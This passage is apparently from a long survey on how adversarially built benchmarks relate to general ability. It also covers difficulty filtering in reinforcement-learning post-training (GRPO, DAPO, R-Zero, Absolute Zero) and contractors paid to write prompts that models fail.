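Size is a less convincing explanation, although HellaSwag's validation set is about eight times the size of WinoGrande's development set. When Heineman and colleagues drew random subsets of six tests, some of the tests improved little beyond about 1,000 questions. A thousand questions from ARC Easy predicted the larger models' results better than all of MMLU, and 300 were less noisy than AutoBencher, a machine-written test with more than 30,000 questions. Penedo and colleagues cut their larger tests to 1,000 questions and still considered HellaSwag one of the most reliable.

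Filtering could have helped indirectly by making HellaSwag hard enough to remain useful as models grew. Heineman and colleagues compared public models trained with about as much compute as each size of OLMo 2. For HellaSwag, the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 39.8 at the smallest size to 8.2 at 32 billion parameters, mostly because the models' scores moved closer together. WinoGrande's ratio fell from 14.1 to 6.6, while the ratio for MMLU-Pro, another filtered test, barely changed, from 16.3 to 15.0. The models compared differ in much more than their data, so these results are better evidence about saturation than about choosing a dataset.

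### When the scores favour the wrong data

A test can have perfect decision accuracy even if it measures nothing useful, because decision accuracy depends only on whether the results of small and large models agree. For example, HellaSwag's known faults would not lower its decision accuracy if they affected models of every size alike.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), by researchers at Apple, argues that developers who keep adjusting their data to raise benchmark scores are selecting text for those benchmarks, whether they mean to or not. To see what happens when the target is explicit, the researchers did the following:

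1. Take the training questions (not the test questions) from ten standard benchmarks, including HellaSwag and WinoGrande.
2. Rank 10 million web documents by their similarity to each question.
3. Give each document the best rank it got from any question.
4. Train a classifier to recognize the top tenth and use it to filter the full collection.

Across more than 500 models, this matched the benchmark results of DCLM-Baseline with less than half the compute, but the researchers report that the gain came with a loss of broader abilities. When they used 39 other benchmarks as the target instead, the models still did at least as well as the baselines on the original ten. A wide range of tests therefore seems a safer guide than the handful that developers usually report.

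Two papers illustrate the drawbacks of a narrow target. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes filters aimed at two groups of tasks, one with three tasks and the other with seven. On two web datasets, text selected for the group of three gave scores about 1.7 points below random selection on the group of seven. Text selected for the group of seven beat random selection on those tasks by 3.3 and 1.8 points. In *DAiSy* (2026), a method that selects data during training picked more scientific and academic text as the researchers made it follow its benchmark target more closely. The share of such text rose from 16% to 37%.

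*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to showing how benchmark scores could mislead a developer. The researchers filtered French and English text for linguistic quality and trained models on it. The models wrote more fluent and coherent text but had mediocre benchmark scores. The researchers then continued training on data that deliberately included test sets, which raised the scores to a competitive level but somewhat harmed the writing. A developer looking only at the benchmarks would have preferred the contaminated models. Godey and colleagues also warn that common quality classifiers can accidentally increase the amount of leaked test material.

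These studies show that a developer can raise a benchmark score while making something else worse. None of them documents a team that chose a worse dataset because of HellaSwag or WinoGrande, and none attributes the problem to adversarial construction. Any small set of tests would pose the same risk.

### Scores on adversarial tests and general ability

If adversarially built tests work as general guides to model quality, they may not measure anything besides general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated this possibility for a wide range of tests that researchers present as measures of safety, including tests of robustness to adversarial examples. They describe their analysis as the first of its kind across many safety benchmarks. They use "safetywashing" to mean misrepresenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

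They first gave each model a capability score based on twelve tests: HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA, COPA, LAMBADA, ARC Challenge, MMLU, MedQA, LogiQA, GSM8K, MATH and BIG-Bench Hard. They rescaled the results so that each test had the same average and spread across models, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the twelve results that varied most between models. Among the 26 chat models, this score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in test results. It ranged from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

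Next, they computed the rank correlation between this score and each safety test. The correlation is 100% if both put the models in the same order and −100% if the orders are opposite. They counted anything below 40% as low. They also computed the correlation with the amount of computing used in training.

| Test | What a model has to withstand | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training computing |
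|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Hypotheses that people wrote to fool BERT and RoBERTa | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| AdvGLUE | Typos, paraphrases and other changes to ordinary test items | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Word changes optimized against newer models | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Prompts that people wrote to get around refusals | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that a language model wrote and refined | −42.8% | −22.5% |
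| GCG | Strings of tokens optimized to get around refusals | −28.4% | −9.2% |

ANLI tracks general ability about as well as the twelve capability tests that define it. ANLI's correlation with the tests' combined score was 81.5%. If that score captures 70.8% of the tests' variation, a typical test has a correlation with it of about 84%, the square root of 0.708. This is a fairer comparison than the tests' average correlation with one another, 67.5%, which makes ANLI's figure look very high.

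The researchers could compare AdvGLUE with the unaltered versions of the same tasks, which had a correlation of 61.7% with capability, slightly lower than that of the adversarial versions. Altering the text to fool older models had therefore not made the test any more distinct from general ability.

The difference was even larger for image classifiers. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary ImageNet accuracy. The correlation was −41.8% for accuracy under an attack that calculates small changes to each picture to mislead the model being tested.

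Ren and colleagues concluded that fixed adversarial tests such as ANLI may once have measured something distinct but had become largely indistinguishable from overall performance, while attack-based measures had not. They recommended that the makers of new safety tests report how strongly scores correlate with capability, and said safety researchers should spend less time on problems that larger models will probably solve anyway. They added that a low correlation doesn't make a test good.

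The contrast between fixed tests and attacks is weaker for language models than for images. The jailbreak prompts came from an existing collection of attacks developed by people or programs, so, like ANLI's questions, they did not adapt to each model. The two tests differ in their task instead. ANLI tests whether a model answers hard questions correctly, while a jailbreak test checks whether it refuses harmful requests, which depends heavily on how its developer trained it to refuse. With at most 26 models, correlations of around −30% are also not clearly different from zero. The image results are better evidence because the fixed tests and the attacks both used classification.

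The capability score is also somewhat circular. HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA, LAMBADA and ARC Challenge were all filtered in some way against models or programs, so adversarially built tests helped define the general ability that Ren and colleagues compared ANLI with. The models in their sample also ranged from half a billion to well over 100 billion parameters, and almost any difficult test will put such models in roughly the same order. The relationship could be much weaker among models of similar strength. The 2026 results of Perez and colleagues fit this, since ANLI separated large models from small ones much more reliably than it ranked the large ones.

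### Two readings of a high correlation

The correlation for ANLI could mean that the test mostly measures general ability. A model that gets better at arithmetic or learns more facts will score higher even if superficial patterns mislead it as easily as before. If so, a high ANLI score provides no information about robustness beyond what an MMLU score provides.

It could also mean that robustness improves with general ability. A model that understands a passage has less need to guess from word overlap, so ANLI might measure a real decline in reliance on shortcuts that accompanies every other improvement. The score would then be informative about robustness, although a developer could get the same improvement just by training a larger model.

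A correlation across models can't distinguish these explanations, because the strongest models would score highest under both. Distinguishing them requires either comparing models of roughly equal general ability or tracking the gap in scores between items where a known shortcut works and items where it fails. If that gap closes as models improve, greater ability is making them more robust.

In Nie and colleagues' original experiments, training on ANLI greatly raised RoBERTa's ANLI scores but barely changed its results on SNLI, MNLI and the word-overlap test. At least in that model, a large gain on ANLI did not indicate a similar gain on the other tests.

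## Choosing post-training problems by whether the model fails them

Developers also use a model's failures to choose what it trains on after pretraining. Much of post-training now consists of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The model writes answers, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more probable. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) describes discarding problems that the model always or never solves as routine. Some researchers train one model to write problems at the edge of another's ability, and companies pay experts for prompts that current models fail.

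### Why a unanimous group teaches nothing

A widely used training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of answers to each problem. Each answer gets a reward, here 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the method compares it with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. With eight answers per problem, the advantages are:

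| Right answers | Average reward | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this with 190 mathematics problems that a small model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. The advantage signal vanished, and the updates came mostly from a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

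How often a group is mixed depends on the pass rate p, the share of attempts that the model gets right. A group of eight answers is mixed with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, which is 99% at a pass rate of 50% but 34% at 5% or 95%. Much of the computing is therefore wasted on groups that are all correct or all wrong. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) reports that 34% of groups were mixed early in the training of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and 44% to 49% for two larger models. Most of the small model's groups were all wrong. With larger models, more of the wasted groups were all correct.

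### Dynamic sampling and pass-rate filters

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced a remedy called dynamic sampling. The model writes 16 answers to each problem, and the system discards every problem with 0 or 16 right answers. It keeps drawing new problems until the batch is full.

They added their changes to GRPO one at a time and tested the resulting 32-billion-parameter models on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions. Plain GRPO scored 30%. Four other changes raised this to 42%, and adding dynamic sampling last raised it to 50%. This was the largest gain, but it might have been different if dynamic sampling had been added first. With dynamic sampling, each training step required more answers, but the model needed fewer steps, so the total training time hardly changed.

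In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) tried stricter filters on a 3-billion-parameter model. They estimated each problem's pass rate from 16 answers during training and refilled the batch after every removal. They averaged scores over five mathematics tests.

| Problems kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 26.3 |
| All except those never solved | 24.9 |
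| All except those always solved | 24.2 |
| All except those never or always solved | 27.3 |
| Pass rate between 10% and 90% | 28.4 |
| Pass rate between 20% and 80% | 29.8 |
| Pass rate between 30% and 70% | 30.1 |
| Pass rate between 40% and 60% | 29.9 |

The drops in the second and third rows are odd, because those filters removed only groups without a learning signal. Bae and colleagues argue that training needs a balance between rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones. Chance could also explain the drops, since a single AIME question moves the average by 0.7 points. The steady rise across the stricter filters is more convincing than any one row. For the model with 7 billion parameters, the scores were 39.6 without a filter, 39.9 without the unanimous groups and 41.8 with the 30–70% filter.

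They also give a mathematical reason to prefer a pass rate p near 50%, where the variance of the reward, p(1 − p), is highest. They state that the distance between the starting model and the best model that training could reach is at least p(1 − p) ÷ 2β², where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. This inequality is wrong, because with β = 0.1 and p = 50% it gives a minimum of 12.5, while their own exact formula gives a distance of 4.3. At a pass rate of 10%, the exact distance is 6.7, so by their measure harder problems are better when β = 0.1.

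### Are harder problems better?

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, compared training subsets of equal size. They had each model attempt each of the 7,473 grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K's training set five times. They then trained it on the easiest tenth, the hardest tenth, a tenth of medium difficulty or a random tenth. The table shows the gains on GSM8K's test set in percentage points.

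| Model | Easiest | Medium | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

The hardest problems always helped most, but their lead over a random selection was only one to five points. For the first three models, the gap between hard and easy problems was much larger, mainly because they learned so little from the easy ones. For Qwen3-4B, only 4% of the groups from the easiest problems were mixed, compared with 34% from the hardest. Llama started out weaker, so even its easiest problems produced mixed groups 21% of the time.

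This also helps reconcile the result with Bae and colleagues' finding that medium difficulty has an advantage. The hardest tenth of an easy dataset still contains many problems that the model sometimes solves, while the hardest tenth of a more difficult dataset might contain almost none. *QUBRIC* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to open-ended prompts graded against written criteria, kept prompts with pass rates between 20% and 50%. Removing that filter lowered the score on hard prompts by 6.8 points. Of the ranges tested, 10–30% gave the weakest results, though it also left less than half as much training data.

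Some of the improvement on GSM8K may come from learning to give answers in the form the checker expects, rather than from better mathematical ability. Qwen3-4B gained 34 points, so it started at no more than 66%, but Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, measured 88% for the model's base version, before any post-training. Pikus and colleagues also report that only the model trained on the hardest problems improved on a much more difficult 15-question test, from 33.3% to 40.0%, a gain of one question.

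### How much the filter adds to a full recipe

The benefit looks smaller in longer training runs with other improvements already in place. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) first tested two filters separately. One ignored unanimous groups, and the other permanently dropped any problem once its pass rate reached 90%. Each raised the score at which training seemed likely to level off. The researchers then combined their best choices and removed one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most of these runs approached a similar final score and differed mainly in how quickly they reached it. The loss function, numerical precision and the way the system overlapped writing answers with training mattered more.

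Other studies found drawbacks in dynamic sampling itself. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that, with groups of eight, dynamic sampling hindered improvement after about 75 steps and used more compute. It suggests that dynamic sampling can remove a problem's correct answers and leave only the bad ones, but this doesn't match DAPO's method, which removes whole groups. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) gives a better argument, proving that on problems with a pass rate below 50%, dynamic sampling strengthens the penalty on wrong answers more than the reward for right ones. The model then learns to avoid particular mistakes more than it learns the rare correct solution.

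A discarded group may also come from a problem the model can sometimes solve. At a pass rate of 5%, two-thirds of groups of eight attempts contain no right answer. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) therefore gives difficult problems more attempts instead of dropping them, but this can take many attempts. According to a formula in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), getting at least one right and one wrong answer takes 1 ÷ (p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts on average, where p is the pass rate. That is 3 attempts at a pass rate of 50%, about 10 at 10% and 100 at 1%.

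There is less evidence on whether filtering improves models on tasks they weren't trained on. Bae and colleagues tested only mathematics. *IFDECORATOR* (2025), which introduces a system for training models to follow detailed instructions, found that filtering by difficulty was essential for that skill but had little effect on general ability.

### Similar to adversarial filtering, with a different target

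These filters seem to have developed separately from the work on adversarial datasets. DAPO cites no paper on such datasets and justifies dynamic sampling entirely by how GRPO computes advantages. Bae and colleagues instead cite the "zone of proximal development," the idea in education that people learn best from tasks just beyond what they can do alone. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* compares the discarded problems to exam questions that everybody passes or fails, which don't help rank students.

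The methods also differ in what they keep:

| | AFLite | Humanity's Last Exam | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that determines difficulty | A separate, fixed model | Several fixed models | The model in training |
| Problems it always solves | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Problems it never solves | Kept | Kept | Dropped for that step |
| Source of the correct answer | Human labels | Experts | An answer key, applied by a program |

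Dropping problems that the model never solves gives some protection against faulty answer keys. If a problem's key is wrong, usually all of the model's sampled answers are marked wrong, so DAPO drops the problem, whereas the filter behind Humanity's Last Exam kept such problems.

The protection is weaker when the model has learned to solve nearly all the sound problems. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) warns that small errors by the checking program, incomplete tests of computer code and lopsided answer keys can then dominate the remaining learning signal. The model's developers repeated pass-rate filtering between major stages of training, removing more easy problems as the model improved. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes filtering before and during training, and reports that filtering during training still brought substantial benefits after the first filter.

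The filtering for *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025), a model that writes code for designing computer chips, is closer to the older kind. Its developers started with about 16,000 problems and kept only the 3,100 that two other models had failed in all five attempts. To reduce the risk of faulty problems, they also required that a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had produced a solution that matched the reference code. The model's responses grew steadily longer when it was trained on the filtered set, but became shorter for a while without the filter. This is weak support for the filter, because longer responses are not necessarily more accurate.

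### Models that write problems for other models

A filter needs an existing supply of problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single model both write the problems and solve them. The model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. One of the three parts then becomes the unknown: the solver has to predict the output, find an input that gives the output, or reconstruct the program from examples. Running code also checks the answers, so no person has to label anything. The problem writer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds:

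reward = 0 if the success rate is 0 or 1, and 1 − success rate otherwise

If the solver makes eight attempts, a problem it solves once earns a reward of 0.875, and a problem it solves four times earns 0.5. The reward is therefore highest for problems that the solver can barely solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favoring moderate difficulty.

Training raised the average score on coding and mathematics tests by 5.7 points for a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 points for one with 7 billion and 13.2 points for one with 14 billion. Most of the gain was in mathematics, although the models had practiced only on code. The reward for difficulty seems to have contributed little. In a separate experiment, training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average from 39.8 to 46.8, and the average still reached 45.4 when the researchers left the problem writer untrained.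 It reached only 43.8 when they didn't show the writer the earlier problems that its new ones were supposed to differ from. Variety may therefore have mattered more than aiming at the edge of the solver's ability.

R-Zero, from Huang and colleagues, works without a program to check the answers. It starts with two copies of one model, a "Challenger" that writes mathematics questions and a "Solver" that answers them:

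1. The Solver answers each question ten times. The most common answer counts as correct, and p is the share of answers that match it.
2. The Challenger gets a reward of 1 − 2|p − ½|, less a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. Five matching answers out of ten earn 1, seven earn 0.6, and ten earn nothing.
3. The trained Challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the system keeps those with three to seven matching answers.
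4. The Solver trains on these questions, and the process repeats.

The table shows average scores on seven mathematics tests. The middle column shows scores for the Solver when it trained on questions from an untrained Challenger.

| Model | Before | Untrained Challenger | Full R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
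| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

Training the Challenger helped all four models, though Qwen3-8B got about two-thirds of its gain without that training. On three tests of general reasoning, Qwen3-4B improved from 26.3 to 31.2, but only to 26.7 without the filter in the third step. The filter removes questions that are too easy, but also many that are unclear, because the Solver tends to answer those inconsistently. The experiment doesn't show how much each kind of removal contributed to the gain.

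### When self-made problems stop helping

Repeating the process eventually made R-Zero's models worse. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round, while the 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds and then declined sharply. The labels also became less accurate over the same period. VentureBeat reports that the majority answer, judged against a stronger model, was correct for 79% of the questions in the first round but only 63% in the third. Huang told the outlet that this was a fundamental problem for such systems.

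The reward makes this problem hard to avoid, because the majority answer becomes less reliable as the Challenger gets better at finding questions that divide the Solver's answers. By the third round, the Solver was being trained on a wrong answer for more than a third of the questions. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) estimates a similar decline for VisPlay, a related system for questions about images, whose label accuracy fell from 72% to 61% in three rounds. Bad labels are a likely cause of the decline in R-Zero's scores, but the figures show only that the two happened together.

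Researchers have tried several ways around this. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, use majority votes for mathematics, but for programming the problem writer also produces tests to check the code. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but shows the Challenger a few human-written examples and mixes human problems into the Solver's training. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution* uses a program to write questions about an image and compute their answers from a structured description of it. A model produces the description, so each claim still needs a separate check.

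Not every system declines within a few rounds. *MM-Zero* (2026), a system for questions about images, was still improving after five rounds. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the same basic design to agents that search for information, and reports that they match or exceed strong agents trained on curated questions.

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) comes closest to adversarial data collection. Its Challenger gets a higher reward when the Solver scores lower, without the usual preference for medium difficulty. A separate penalty keeps the Challenger close to its original way of writing, because otherwise it could lower the Solver's score with meaningless text. The human checks in ANLI served a similar purpose.

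The papers on these systems also name inspirations from outside adversarial data collection and filtering. Zhao and colleagues compare their system to AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, and say that research on automatically designed training environments inspired their reward. *LongZero* (2026) likewise traces this family of systems to AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that learned Go the same way.

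### Paying experts to find failures

The third practice most directly resembles adversarial data collection. Outlier, a platform that recruits people to train AI, asks applicants in *Outsmart Artificial Intelligence with Your Human Brilliance* for a prompt that will "stump the AI model." Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, advertised $50 to $70 an hour in *Expert Prompt Curators for Advanced AI Evaluation Dataset* for prompts that existing systems could not solve without searching the internet. The client, an unnamed AI laboratory, wanted the prompts for a test much like Humanity's Last Exam. Neither page mentions earlier research, which is normal for job advertisements, so the documented similarity is again in method.

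Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States. The figure doesn't show how many of them wrote prompts that models fail. One contractor in the article transcribed videos and rated the quality of AI-generated ones. A Chinese news report from 凤凰网, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them," 2026), describes a Mercor project where several hundred people wrote typical user questions, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria. The report doesn't mention any requirement that the model fail the questions.

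Advertised pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that rate for attorneys. On December 4, 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed median rates for work in law, medicine and finance from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. These figures cover all kinds of training work, so they don't show whether companies pay extra for prompts that the model fails.

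The work also gets harder as models improve. In The Information's article *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers*, a linguistics expert said he had found three or four tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 could not do, but only one or two that GPT-5 could not. If he spent ten hours a week on this at $60 an hour (both figures are invented), the cost of a successful task would have risen from about $170 to $400, whereas an ANLI example actually cost about a dollar.

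These reports and advertisements describe recruitment and pay, but they don't compare models trained with and without the resulting prompts. Such a comparison would need a second group of equally qualified experts who write prompts without trying to make a model fail. It would be worth running because, in the earlier randomized experiments, fooling the model was not what made a question useful for training. Hourly pay may encourage fewer trick questions than a prize for each success, but the advertisements don't explain how the companies check whether a model failed a prompt because it was difficult or because the reference answer was wrong.
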